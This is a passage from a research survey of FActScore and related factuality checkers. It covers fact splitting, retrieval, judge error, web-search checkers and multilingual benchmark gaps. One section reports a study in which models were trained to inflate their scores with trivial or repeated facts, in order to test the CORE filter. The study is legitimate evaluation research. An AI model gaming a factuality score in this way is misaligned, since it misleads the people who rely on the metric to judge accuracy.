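The penalty lowers A's score from 0.75 to 0.58, B's from 1.0 to 0.22, and the model's from 0.875 to 0.40. It puts A ahead of B, as F1@8 does, but lowers B's score far more than F1@8 does. It has no effect on responses with ten or more facts, so it rarely matters for full biographies, but it can dominate the score for short answers. The program also reports the score without the penalty as "init_score", and setting the option "gamma" to 0 turns the penalty off.

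The FActScore software can detect refusals, but this feature is off by default. Unless users turn it on or remove refusals themselves, the program may split an apology into "facts" and score them.

### Trivial, repeated and uncheckable facts

If all facts count equally, a model can raise its score with uninformative or repeated facts. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that repeating "Biden is a human" ten times would earn a perfect score. To test how much such facts can raise scores, they trained two models to write biographies that were either uninformative or repetitive. A Mistral model generated the training texts by imitating a handful of examples that the researchers had written.

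| FActScore of biographies | Standard | With the CORE filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% |

GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that contains little information about most people, scored far higher with empty statements than Mistral did with normal biographies. Jiang and colleagues also inserted false statements into good biographies and found that, after they added enough trivial sentences, the altered texts scored higher than the originals.

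Their remedy, CORE, selects which facts to count before anyone checks them. It never keeps two facts if one implies the other, so "Collins was a pilot" drops out when "Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11" is present. It also weights each fact by how surprising it is:

weight = −log P(fact | statements true of almost anyone in the category)

For biographies, those statements include "this person exists" and "this person is famous". A fact that is 99% likely given these statements has a weight of about 0.01, and one that is 1% likely has a weight of about 4.6. CORE then keeps the set of compatible facts with the highest total weight and discards facts that the general statements already imply. This also stops a model from gaining credit by making contradictory claims. If a text says that a coin landed heads, landed tails, and landed both ways, CORE keeps only the last, impossible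 statement and gives the text 0.

The CORE filter changes the score of normal biographies by only about four points. When *DnDScore* (2024) applied CORE to ordinary model outputs, the score changed by less than two points for most ways of preparing the facts and by almost four for one. Padding is therefore a minor problem for models that nobody has trained to exploit the score, but it becomes serious when developers use FActScore as a training target, as some already do. CORE also relies on other language models to judge which facts imply which, so their errors affect the score.

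FActScore's method extracts everything in a text, including statements that can't be checked. This works for biographies but not for advice, opinions or metaphors. Song and colleagues found that SAFE, which borrows FActScore's splitting prompt, extracted "facts" such as "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better". VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with the details needed to identify it. Annotators who compared its lists with SAFE's preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. VeriScore extracted about two verifiable claims per sentence from biographies and almost none from fiction.

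Even claims selected as verifiable can be hard to verify. When Song and colleagues had people compare 320 such claims with Google Search results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and were inconclusive for 42%. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported. Like FActScore, it therefore measures how much of a text the retrieved evidence supports, and one minus the score can greatly overstate how much of the text is false.

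### How finely to split

FActScore also depends on what counts as one fact. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of splitting a sentence by GPT-4, which says when and where Alfred Hitchcock died and describes his films as thrilling, suspenseful and still an inspiration. FActScore's prompt produced six facts, including the full date of death as a single fact. The researchers found 15 by hand, with the day, month and year separate. If every detail except the year were supported, the sentence would score 83% with the first list and 93% with the second.

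Overlapping facts also distort the score, because one error can make several of them false. One of the examples that FActScore gives InstructGPT to imitate says that Michael Collins joined NASA's third group of astronauts in 1963. The example splits this into five statements, each repeating the one before and adding a detail, from his becoming an astronaut to the year he joined the group. If the year were wrong, only the last statement would be false, but if he had never been an astronaut, all five would be.

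To measure the overall effect, Wanner and colleagues ran seven splitting methods on the same biographies of 500 people, written by twelve models. The table shows four of the methods. "Faithful" is the share of extracted facts that the original sentence supports.

| Splitting method | Facts per biography | Faithful | Average FActScore | GPT-4's FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from WiCE, a fact-checking dataset | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% | 54.8% |
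| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% | 55.9% |
| Wanner and colleagues' prompt, for very small facts | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% | 51.1% |
| Grammar parser | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% | 35.6% |

The averages range from 24.1% to 35.3%, and nearly all of that range comes from the grammar parser. It turned "civil rights" into the statement "Rights are civil", which an encyclopaedia is unlikely to confirm. The other six methods, which all prompt a language model, gave averages between 33.0% and 35.3%, even though the finest produced more than twice as many facts as the coarsest. GPT-4 ranked first with all six but third with the parser, behind ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B. Misreading sentences therefore distorts the scores more than splitting them more or less finely.

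Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any fact that the original sentence doesn't support, so that the splitter's errors aren't counted against the subject model. This raised the parser's average only to 27.6%, still well below the rest. They propose a measure of splitting quality, DecompScore, which counts the faithful facts a method extracts per biography. Their own prompt scored highest, at 42.3, against 31.7 for FActScore's. But DecompScore doesn't penalise repetition, so a splitter could also score well by producing many overlapping facts like those about Collins.

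Recent language models rarely distort an English sentence when they split it into facts. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 extracted facts by hand and found that only one misrepresented the original text, while another 13 (3.2%) made sense only in context. A fact such as "His notable film credits include *The Game*", which FActScore's prompt extracted from one biography, doesn't identify the person it describes.

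Rewriting each fact so that it stands alone solves this problem but makes facts longer and more repetitive, as *DnDScore* found. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes the same trade-off and concludes that neither the smallest nor the largest facts are ideal. *TriQua* (2026) tries to avoid it by extracting a simple core fact and attaching qualifiers such as dates and places.

Some claims lose their meaning when they are split. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that winning a karate championship solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A checker could confirm both the victory and the reputation without learning whether the victory strengthened the reputation. Such claims are rare in biographies but common in explanations and historical analysis.

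Splitting claims into facts can also make fact-checking less accurate when a claim passes only if all of its facts pass. *DecMetrics* (2025) found a slight drop in accuracy under this rule, because one minor detail that was hard to verify could make the whole claim fail. FActScore avoids this by giving partial credit.

For comparing models, the ranking matters more than the exact scores, and it seems fairly stable. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, replaced both the splitter and the judge with freely available models and rescored ten of the original systems. Every score fell, GPT-4's from 73.1% to 50.1% on the same biographies, but the ranking was the same as when ChatGPT was the judge. Because they changed both steps at once, it is unclear how much of the fall came from splitting and how much from judging.

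## How a program checks each fact

Min and colleagues used the automatic version of FActScore, which they call an estimator, to score 6,500 biographies. Checking them by hand would have cost about $26,000.

### One fact, four tests

One fact in the study is "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian". The program handles it in three steps:

1. **Splitting.** The program cuts the biography into sentences and sends each one to InstructGPT with some worked examples. InstructGPT returns a list of atomic facts, including this one.
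2. **Retrieval.** The program finds Oboh's page in a copy of English Wikipedia from April 2023 and cuts it into passages of up to 256 tokens (words or parts of words). A retriever, a model that ranks passages by how well they match a query, picks the best five.
3. **Judging.** The judge model receives the five passages, the fact and the question "True or False?" If the program can read the judge's probabilities, it compares those for "True" and "False". With ChatGPT it can't, so it looks for either word in the reply.

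The correct label is "not-supported", because the page describes Oboh as a Canadian architect. A small LLaMA model answered "True" even when given the passages. Min and colleagues attribute this to a strong association between his name and Nigerian nationality.

An optional second test uses token probabilities instead of asking a model for a verdict. A different model hides each token of the fact in turn and estimates the probability of that token given the source. The program averages these probabilities and accepts the fact if the average is above 0.3. This test correctly rejected the claim about Oboh.

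Min and colleagues compared four variants:

- **No context:** the judge sees only the fact and has to rely on what it learned in training.
- **Retrieval:** the judge also sees the five passages.
- **Masking:** the program uses only the masking test.
- **Retrieval plus masking:** the program accepts a fact only if both tests accept it.

FActScore also tested having the model turn each fact into a question and compare answers, which worked less well. For the supported fact that Oboh is an architect, the question was what his job was, and the answer was "Vice President". That was also true, but it didn't match the expected answer, so the program rejected the fact.

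### How far off the scores are

The table shows each variant's estimated FActScore, with its distance from the human score in brackets. Min and colleagues call this distance the error rate.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 (7.5) | 50.0 (8.3) | 50.0 (21.5) |
| ChatGPT as judge, no context | 82.1 (39.6) | 90.1 (31.7) | 74.8 (3.3) |
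| ChatGPT, retrieval | 47.6 (5.1) | 65.1 (6.8) | 72.3 (0.8) |
| ChatGPT, retrieval plus masking | 37.3 (5.2) | 53.6 (4.7) | 62.8 (8.7) |
| LLaMA as judge, no context | 49.6 (7.1) | 50.5 (7.8) | 36.8 (34.7) |
| LLaMA, retrieval | 56.6 (14.1) | 75.4 (17.1) | 71.6 (0.1) |
| Masking only | 57.3 (14.8) | 72.0 (13.7) | 72.9 (1.4) |
| LLaMA, retrieval plus masking | 41.1 (1.4) | 58.7 (0.4) | 61.6 (9.9) |

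When ChatGPT checked facts in biographies it had written, without retrieved passages, it labeled 90% as supported, though people found support for only 58%. Adding retrieved passages reduced this gap from 31.7 percentage points to 6.8, and reduced the gap for InstructGPT's biographies from 39.6 points to 5.1.

The paper's summary gives an error rate of under 2%. That holds only when the best variant is chosen for each subject model: LLaMA with both tests for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and a single test for PerplexityAI. No variant stays under 2 points for all three. Choosing the best one for a new subject model would require human labels, which the program is meant to make unnecessary.

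Min and colleagues therefore advise running two variants, ChatGPT with retrieval and LLaMA with both tests, and reporting how well their scores correlate. Across twelve models and a set of human-written biographies, the correlation was 0.99. But the scores themselves can still differ. GPT-4 scored 73.1% with the ChatGPT variant and 59.9% with the LLaMA variant.

### Mistakes that cancel out

Random guessing has an error rate of 7.5 points on InstructGPT's biographies, not much worse than ChatGPT with retrieval. The error rate compares averages, so wrong judgements in opposite directions cancel out.

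Suppose a biography contains ten facts and Wikipedia supports six of them, so its true score is 60%.

| | Supported facts rejected | Unsupported facts accepted | Estimated score | Error | Facts misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 2 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 60% | 0 points | 4 |
| Judge B | 0 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 70% | 10 points | 1 |

Judge A mislabels four facts but has an error rate of zero because its mistakes cancel out in the overall score, while Judge B mislabels only one fact and has a higher error rate. Min and colleagues therefore also report F1 for finding unsupported facts, which would be 0.50 for Judge A and 0.86 for Judge B.

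The same thing happened in FActScore's results on ChatGPT's biographies. LLaMA with both tests was off by only 0.4 points on the overall score, but its F1 was 0.71. ChatGPT with retrieval was off by 6.8 points and had an F1 of 0.80. It judged individual facts better, but most of its mistakes were in the same direction, accepting facts that Wikipedia didn't support.

Whether mistakes cancel also depends on the subject model. If p is the true share of supported facts, r the share of supported facts that the judge rejects, and a the share of unsupported facts that it accepts, then:

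estimated score = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × a

If r and a are both 20%, a judge correctly estimates 50% when half the facts are supported. But it estimates 62% when 70% are supported, and 74% when 90% are. The judge's error rates are the same each time, but a more accurate subject model gives it more supported facts to reject by mistake. This may partly explain why LLaMA with both tests was nearly exact for ChatGPT but scored PerplexityAI about 10 points too low.

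The estimator could make much larger errors on newer models such as GPT-4o than it did in the 2023 study. Human scores in that study ranged from 42.5% to 71.5%, while Zhao and colleagues, using their own checker, scored GPT-4o's biographies at 90.5% to 94.5%, depending on length.

### Why the judge gets facts wrong

Min and colleagues examined 30 mistakes that ChatGPT made when checking facts against retrieved passages. In 70% of them, the five passages contained no direct evidence for or against the fact. Some facts can't be settled by a short passage. To reject a claim that an actor appeared in a film, for example, a checker may have to read the whole page and find no mention of it. In another 17%, irrelevant passages led ChatGPT to the wrong answer, and it answered correctly when given only the right passage. In only 3% did it answer incorrectly despite having the right passage.

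A better retriever may not help much. Min and colleagues compared two sizes of their retriever with BM25, a much older method that matches words, and got nearly identical results. All three searched only the subject's own page.

Human labellers could consult the rest of Wikipedia, but the program couldn't. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, which says that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's page doesn't mention this, so FActScore rejects it, although the film's page confirms it.

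### Searching the web instead

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, replaces the single Wikipedia page with Google Search. It splits the text into facts, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, and checks whether it is relevant to the prompt. For each relevant fact, it writes up to five search queries, one after another, and reaches a verdict from the results. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts up to 13 calls to a model or search engine for one relevant fact.

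SAFE agreed with human ratings on 72% of about 16,000 facts, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*. Zhao and colleagues later ran an independent test on 786 facts from biographies. Three people with full web access labelled each fact, and the majority decided its final label.

| Checker | Agreement with people | Cost per text | Time per text |
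|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

Zhao and colleagues built their own checker, BAFE, which tries Wikipedia first and runs one web search for any fact Wikipedia doesn't support. They think it did better than SAFE partly because search results are short extracts that can mislead a judge, and because SAFE's repeated searches often returned the same pages.

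The comparison is somewhat unfair to FActScore, which is meant to reject true facts that Wikipedia doesn't mention.

The source used to check facts can affect the score more than the model being tested. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) used VeriScore to check biographies written by a small Llama model and several retrained versions of it. The original model's factual precision was 35% when checked against web search results but 14% against the person's Wikipedia article, and the ranking of the versions also changed. Some of this gap may come from retrieval, because the Wikipedia check searched for matching words in extracts of only 25 words.

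Amatya and colleagues also checked VeriScore's web verdicts by hand. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims, and VeriScore matched 84% of the labels they agreed on. It was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. VeriScore therefore probably underestimates models' accuracy, whereas ChatGPT with retrieval overestimated it in the 2023 study.

Web results also change over time, so the same text can get a different score later. Bang and colleagues think search engines are better for checking against current information, but *HalluLens* uses a fixed source because it tests consistency with training data. *IUQ* (2026) also avoids web search, to keep its results reproducible. Its method is close to the 2023 one. It retrieves Wikipedia passages with the same family of retriever and uses GPT-4o as the judge.

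### Replacing the commercial models

To replace FActScore's commercial models in *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann first tested four freely available ones as judges on the human-labelled facts from 2023.

| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 |
| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 |
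| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 |

Lage and Ostermann chose Gemma as the judge because it had the smallest total error. They chose Olmo to split sentences because it did this almost as well as Gemma and its training data are public, though it was far too lenient as a judge. Qwen's score was within 0.3 points for InstructGPT but almost 19 points too low for PerplexityAI, so testing a judge on only one subject model can be misleading.

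Their scores for ten of the original systems correlated at more than 0.99 with those from both variants that Min and colleagues recommended. But their scores were 8 to 25 points lower than those from the ChatGPT judge and 4 to 14 points lower than those from the LLaMA judge.

Gemma's judging probably explains only a small part of the drop. On the human-labelled facts, its estimates were within about 5 points of those from ChatGPT with retrieval. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from Olmo's splitting or from other changes to the software. FActScores from different versions of the program can't be compared.

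### The strongest checkers so far

Newer checkers are designed to search less or to search better. *VeriFastScore* (2025) trains one model to extract and verify all of a text's claims together, which makes it 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore. *FactReasoner* (2025) also assesses claims together, using probabilities to model how the claims and retrieved passages support or contradict one another.

EAVer, from September 2026, trains a small model to run the whole process. The model lists a text's claims, groups those about the same person or thing, and rates its confidence in each. If it is highly confident about a whole group, it gives its verdicts immediately. Otherwise it searches, writes a short note on what it found, and uses the note to check the related claims.

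Zheng and colleagues compared it with older checkers on FaStFact-Bench, a set of claims labelled by people. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The older search-based checkers used GPT-4.1, though VeriFastScore used its own trained model for verdicts.

| Checker | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted | Searches per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 60.9 | 50.3% | 19.2 |
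| SAFE | 62.1 | 65.6% | 106.9 |
| FActScore | 64.6 | 47.4% | 35.9 |
| VeriFastScore | 65.0 | 36.3% | 15.6 |
| FIRE, which searches until it can decide | 69.3 | 48.1% | 37.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 72.2 | 42.1% | 0 |
| EAVer | 74.1 | 35.9% | 3.1 |

EAVer did best, but it accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. SAFE scored below FActScore here, the reverse of Zhao and colleagues' result. A likely reason is that this version of FActScore also searched the web, which removed SAFE's main advantage. The comparison isn't exact, because each checker extracts its own claims and the test scores only the claims that closely match human-written ones.

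Claude Opus 4.8 beat every older search-based checker without looking anything up. In 2023, ChatGPT accepted almost every claim when it had no passages to check against. Claude still accepted 42% of the unsupported claims, and a judge that relies on memory is likely to do worse on subjects that its training data barely cover.

Another approach is to check simple sentences whole and split only complicated ones, as *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) does. When the evidence leaves part of a sentence unresolved, the program writes a new claim about that part and searches again. In one test with GPT-4o-mini, this second, more specific search raised the share of unsupported sentences the program caught from 16% to 52%. Doubling the number of results from the first search instead lowered the share to 11%.

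Research reports are harder to check than biographies because their claims often depend on technical details. On such claims, *DeepFact* (2026) reports 83.4% accuracy for its own checker, an AI agent that investigates each claim with several detailed searches. The best conventional pipeline reached 58.5%, and the best earlier agent reached 69.1%. Conventional pipelines tended to label a claim unsupported when their search failed.

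Human labels are also less dependable on difficult subjects. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts checking claims about the news scored only 0.39 on a measure of agreement similar to kappa. Reviewers then looked at more than 200 claims that the AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of these cases, the AI was right or the claim was ambiguous, so some of the errors counted against any checker may be mistakes in the labels.

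### The four parts that depend on language

All of these programs were tested mainly on English. To work in another language, a fact-checking program needs four parts that can handle it.

| Part | What it must do in that language |
|---|---|
| Splitter | Find where sentences end, and write accurate, self-contained facts |
| Retriever | Match a fact to the right passage, even when the wording differs |
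| Judge | Understand both the fact and the passage well enough to compare them |
| Source | Contain the information that would confirm or contradict the fact |

With a multilingual model as its judge, the original FActScore program would still give its splitter English examples and look for evidence in English Wikipedia.

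## Which languages the benchmarks cover, and why

Most hallucination benchmarks are in English. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues describe the question-answering tests TruthfulQA and SimpleQA as English-centric, and LongFact, which asks for long answers, as English-only. Several tests are in Chinese, including HalluQA, UHGEval and Chinese SimpleQA. The table also lists SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA; the FACTS Benchmark Suite from Google; and mFAVA, the 30-language set that Obaid ul Islam and colleagues built.

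| Benchmark | Year | Task | Unit that gets a label | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | Answer questions that invite common misconceptions | Whole answer | English |
| HaluEval | 2023 | Spot hallucinations in answers, dialogue and summaries | Whole response | English |
| FActScore | 2023 | Write biographies | Single fact | English |
| HalluQA | 2023 | Answer questions designed to mislead | Whole answer | Chinese |
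| UHGEval | 2023 | Continue news stories | Keyword | Chinese |
| LongFact | 2024 | Write long factual answers | Single fact | English |
| SimpleQA | 2024 | Answer short factual questions | Whole answer | English |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 2024 | Answer short factual questions | Whole answer | Chinese |
| SimpleQA Verified | 2025 | Answer short factual questions | Whole answer | English |
| HalluLens | 2025 | Write short and long answers, and decline questions about things that don't exist | Whole answer or single claim | English |
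| FACTS Benchmark Suite | 2025 | Answer from memory, a document, a web search or an image | Whole response | No scores by language |
| mFAVA | 2025 | Mark hallucinated words in long answers | Span of words | 30, with human labels in five |

Chinese, which Joshi and colleagues put in their top class for available data, shows that a language other than English can have its own benchmarks when it has the resources. HalluQA and Chinese SimpleQA follow the designs of TruthfulQA and SimpleQA but use questions written in Chinese, and UHGEval draws on Chinese news.

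Where the researchers work seems to matter less. Li and colleagues worked at Renmin University of China and the Université de Montréal, but built HaluEval entirely from English data. Even a language with plentiful resources can lack a benchmark. German is also in the top resource class, but Obaid ul Islam and colleagues had to collect their own German labels because most earlier work outside English dealt with translation and summarisation.

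### What AI companies report

AI companies publish a report, often called a system card, with each major model. Recent reports mostly use separate tests for factual accuracy and for performance across languages.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes only one test of factual hallucination, AA-Omniscience, in which the model answers questions on 41 topics from memory. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer scores zero. Mythos 5.1 averaged 0.57 points per question. A model could get that score by answering 70% of the questions correctly and 13% wrongly, and declining the rest. Anthropic doesn't say what language the questions are in.

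For other languages, Anthropic reports results on Global MMLU (GMMLU), which covers 42 languages, and MILU, which covers Indian languages. Both use multiple-choice questions, so a model can pick the right answer by chance and has no opportunity to invent a person or a book. High scores on these tests are therefore only weak evidence about hallucination in free text.

Google's results follow a similar pattern. The table for Gemini 3 Pro that Kellogg (2025) reposted shows 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified and 70.5% on the FACTS suite. The table's multilingual tests are a version of MMLU (91.8%) and Global PIQA, a test of common sense in more than 100 languages (93.4%). The model is thus close to the maximum score on the tests that cover the most languages. On FACTS, Google DeepMind (2025) found that every model it evaluated scored below 70%, with Gemini 3 Pro leading at a slightly revised 68.8%.

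*The FACTS Leaderboard* argues that a robust factuality benchmark should cover different modalities, knowledge sources and response formats, but it does not include languages in that list. Bang and colleagues, who created HalluLens, also leave languages out of their criteria for a good benchmark, which include a variety of topics, prompt styles and response formats.

Anthropic has used at least one multilingual test of factual accuracy, ECLeKTic, which covers 12 languages and asks about facts that Wikipedia documents in only one of them. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model answered 12.1% of the questions incorrectly and replied "Unsure" to 55.2%, which leaves about a third correct. A high rate of "Unsure" replies is expected given the test's design. The results combine all 12 languages, so they don't show which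 languages had the most errors. The September system card lists no ECLeKTic results in its sections on hallucination and languages.

According to Aigazine, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on thousands of prompts modelled on real ChatGPT conversations, using an AI grader that could search the web. About 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect. Prompts like these may include many languages, but an overall rate would mostly reflect the most common languages.

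A separate score for other languages is useful because a new model can improve on a company's main test while getting worse in those languages. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* report gives an example from safety tests, which measure harmful content rather than false statements. Compared with the previous model, the rate of safety-policy violations fell by 0.4 percentage points on the general text test but rose by 5.4 points on the multilingual one.

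### English questions lead to more English questions

New benchmarks often reuse existing datasets, and HaluEval took its questions, conversations, articles and user queries from four English ones. Li and colleagues point out that others can apply their method to different datasets. But ChatGPT wrote only the false versions of correct answers, so repeating the method in another language would first require thousands of items with correct answers.

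Even mFAVA took its 300 test prompts from English sources, half from FAVA, an English hallucination dataset, and half from Natural Questions, a collection of English search queries. The benchmark covers 30 languages, but its questions still reflect what English speakers wanted to know. To train their detector, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues machine-translated about 30,000 English examples into each language, and they describe the resulting data as noisy.

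Stronger multilingual models have made this problem easier to solve. To estimate how often models hallucinate, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also had a language model write 51,133 new questions, about 1,700 per language, with Wikipedia articles as references. This removes the need for an existing set of questions, but it still requires reference articles and people who can check the results.

### Labellers have to read the language

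HaluEval's labellers had to read English well and agree with the researchers' own labels. To repeat this in Bengali, researchers would need to read Bengali or work with someone who does. The labellers also had to look up information with a search engine, which is harder in a language with few web pages.

For mFAVA, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues used Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, to recruit five annotators each for Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, all of which they class as high-resource. Each group labelled 300 texts. The other 25 languages have only silver labels from GPT-4.

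Silver labels are useful but can make a detector look better than it is. On German, the mFAVA detector had an F1 of 89.5 against GPT-4's labels and 65.0 against human ones. One reason is that the detector was trained on similar errors, also written by a model. The human annotators also disagreed at times, and on average they agreed more with GPT-4 than with one another.

Better models can reduce the number of labels people need to make, for example by finding relevant passages or suggesting a verdict. But checking whether the models are right still requires human labels.

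### Reference texts are unevenly distributed

Min and colleagues included people from four world regions in FActScore, but their labellers checked every fact against the English Wikipedia. They marked a claim about charitable donations by Kang Ji-hwan, a South Korean actor, as unsupported. A Korean source might have confirmed the donations, but the rules didn't require labellers to check one.

The FActScore formula works with any knowledge source. In a small trial, Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT to summarise ten research papers on language technology and checked the summaries against the ACL Anthology, a large collection of papers in that field. People found 66.2% of the facts supported and the program estimated 73.6%, an error of about 7 points, which is similar to some of those for biographies. The trial is far too small to settle how well FActScore works on other subjects, but it shows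 that another suitable collection can replace Wikipedia. Many low-resource languages have neither a large Wikipedia nor a substitute.

Retrieval is also harder when the claim and the evidence are in different languages. A Swahili claim and an English passage may describe the same event but share only a few names, so a retriever that matches words, such as BM25, could easily miss the evidence.

Newer models can partly compensate for missing references by comparing a claim in one language with a source in another. This works for well-documented subjects, such as the approval of an Ebola vaccine, but not for a village school or local politician that nobody has written about in any language. Speakers of low-resource languages may often ask about such undocumented subjects.

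### Judge models have improved the most

Min and colleagues tested their 2023 judge models only on English facts, and those models would have been much less capable in other languages. Gemini 3 Pro's scores on multilingual MMLU and Global PIQA suggest that current models work well in many more languages. Of the reasons for the benchmarks' limited language coverage, weak judge models have probably changed the most by 2026.

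Neither test measures how well the judge does its actual task, deciding whether a passage supports a claim. An average over 100 languages can also hide poor results in a few of them, and Anthropic still warns that the quality of Claude's output "varies by language". To find out whether a judge works in a particular language, researchers need human-labelled facts in that language, and labellers are in short supply.

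### Researchers reuse the tests that others use

A new model's score is more informative when other models have taken the same test, so researchers have a good reason to keep using English benchmarks. Within four months of FActScore's release, other researchers were using it to evaluate models. Wanner and colleagues, and later Lage and Ostermann, tested new versions of the method on English biographies from the original study. Reusing those biographies made their comparisons cleaner but provided no evidence about other languages.

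A benchmark can remain influential despite known faults. Bang and colleagues found that TruthfulQA contains wrong reference answers and has leaked into training data, but they still treated it as one of the main benchmarks to analyse.

Stronger multilingual models have done little to change this incentive. If Google added a Bengali factuality test to its reports, competitors might have no published scores on it, and Google would have to run their models itself to make a comparison. Companies also have a commercial reason to publish results on tests that customers recognise. A shared multilingual benchmark would help, but only if several companies adopted it.

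### What human labels would cost

Labelling FActScore's 6,500 biographies by hand would have cost $26,000 at $4 each, and the same work in 100 languages would cost $2.6 million. Min and colleagues put the cost at $65,000 in their conclusion, but that would mean $10 per biography rather than $4. They paid freelancers $15 to $25 an hour.

At those hourly rates, $26,000 pays for 1,040 to 1,733 hours of work. Covering 100 languages would take roughly 104,000 to 173,000 hours from people who can read the language and check facts carefully.

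The price of $4 may also be too low for many languages. It pays for 10 to 16 minutes of work, and the biographies averaged 26 to 41 facts, depending on the system, so labellers had less than 40 seconds per fact. Each labeller received three biographies of the same person and could check them all against the same Wikipedia page, which probably helped.

Without such a page, labellers would have to search for evidence. If this took two minutes per fact, a biography with 34 facts would take 68 minutes and cost about $23 at $20 an hour. The total for 100 languages would be nearly $15 million. Lower wages in some countries could reduce the total, while a shortage of qualified readers could raise it.

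Testing a judge model is much cheaper than labelling every text by hand. Min and colleagues tested theirs on biographies that three systems generated for 183 people, about 505 texts excluding refusals. At $4 per text, a similar test would cost about $2,000 per language, or $200,000 for 100 languages. The judge could then score the remaining texts automatically. Researchers would have to repeat part of the test as models improve, because a judge's error depends on the accuracy of the model it scores.

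A large AI company could easily afford $200,000, but many university groups could not. Recruiting labellers may be harder than funding the work. HaluEval used thirty labellers, so a team of that size in each of 100 languages would require 3,000 people, and online platforms may have few or no qualified workers for many of those languages.

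## Where FActScore fails in other languages

In a new language, errors can enter through any of FActScore's four parts: the splitter, the judge, the source and the retriever. In *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore*, Vu, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) tested each part in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali, which they class as high-, medium- and low-resource. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro 1.0 each wrote 100 biographies per language. Two native speakers of each language then checked the facts under the rules of the 2023 FActScore study. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 in Spanish and Bengali and 0.73 in Arabic.

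Many languages have far fewer resources than Bengali, and the problems are probably worse in those.

The labellers checked each GPT-4 biography against one Wikipedia page in the same language and found support for 83% of the facts in Spanish, 74% in Arabic and 72% in Bengali. These scores exclude refusals and biographies that Vu and colleagues classed as irrelevant. GPT-4 wrote one irrelevant biography in Spanish but 29 in Bengali. Scoring each irrelevant biography as zero would widen the gap between Spanish and Bengali from 11 points to 31.

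### Splitting errors

In each language, three models split the same 175 to 192 sentences into atomic facts. The table shows the average number of errors per sentence.

| Splitter | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

GPT-3.5 made more than twice as many errors in Bengali as in Spanish. GPT-4 also did worse in Bengali, but its error rate there was still below GPT-3.5's in Spanish. Gemma, a small open model, had about the same error rate in all three languages after training on 42,000 examples of split sentences. Those examples were machine-translated from the English FActScore data, so a usable splitter doesn't require new human labels.

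Some splitting errors matter more than others. If the splitter leaves "He played for Real Madrid in 2010" whole, the statement can still be checked, but if it changes Real Madrid to Real Betis, the subject model loses credit for a claim it never made. GPT-3.5 made no errors of the second kind in Spanish, 10 in Arabic and 19 in Bengali. If a Bengali sentence yields about four facts, as ChatGPT's English ones did, those 19 errors affect under 3% of the facts. With a good model, splitting is therefore a fairly small source of error in these languages.

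FActScore also has to find where each sentence ends. *MUCH* (2025), a benchmark for hallucinated claims, covers only English, French, Spanish and German because one splitting algorithm can handle their similar punctuation and common words. Chinese, Arabic or Russian would need a more complicated algorithm.

Simple punctuation rules may work nearly as well as specialised software for splitting text into sentences. *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) links facts to the Wikipedia text that states them in 316 languages. It used sentence-splitting software for 70 of these languages and basic punctuation rules for the other 246. In a human check, 92.6% of the links were correct in the languages with software and 91.4% in those with rules.

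### Judges that accept too much or too little

Vu and colleagues gave four judge models the same facts and passages from Wikipedia in the same language. The table shows the resulting scores for biographies that Gemini Pro wrote about 32 people per language.

| Judge | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers, one Wikipedia page | 75.4 | 61.6 | 57.5 |
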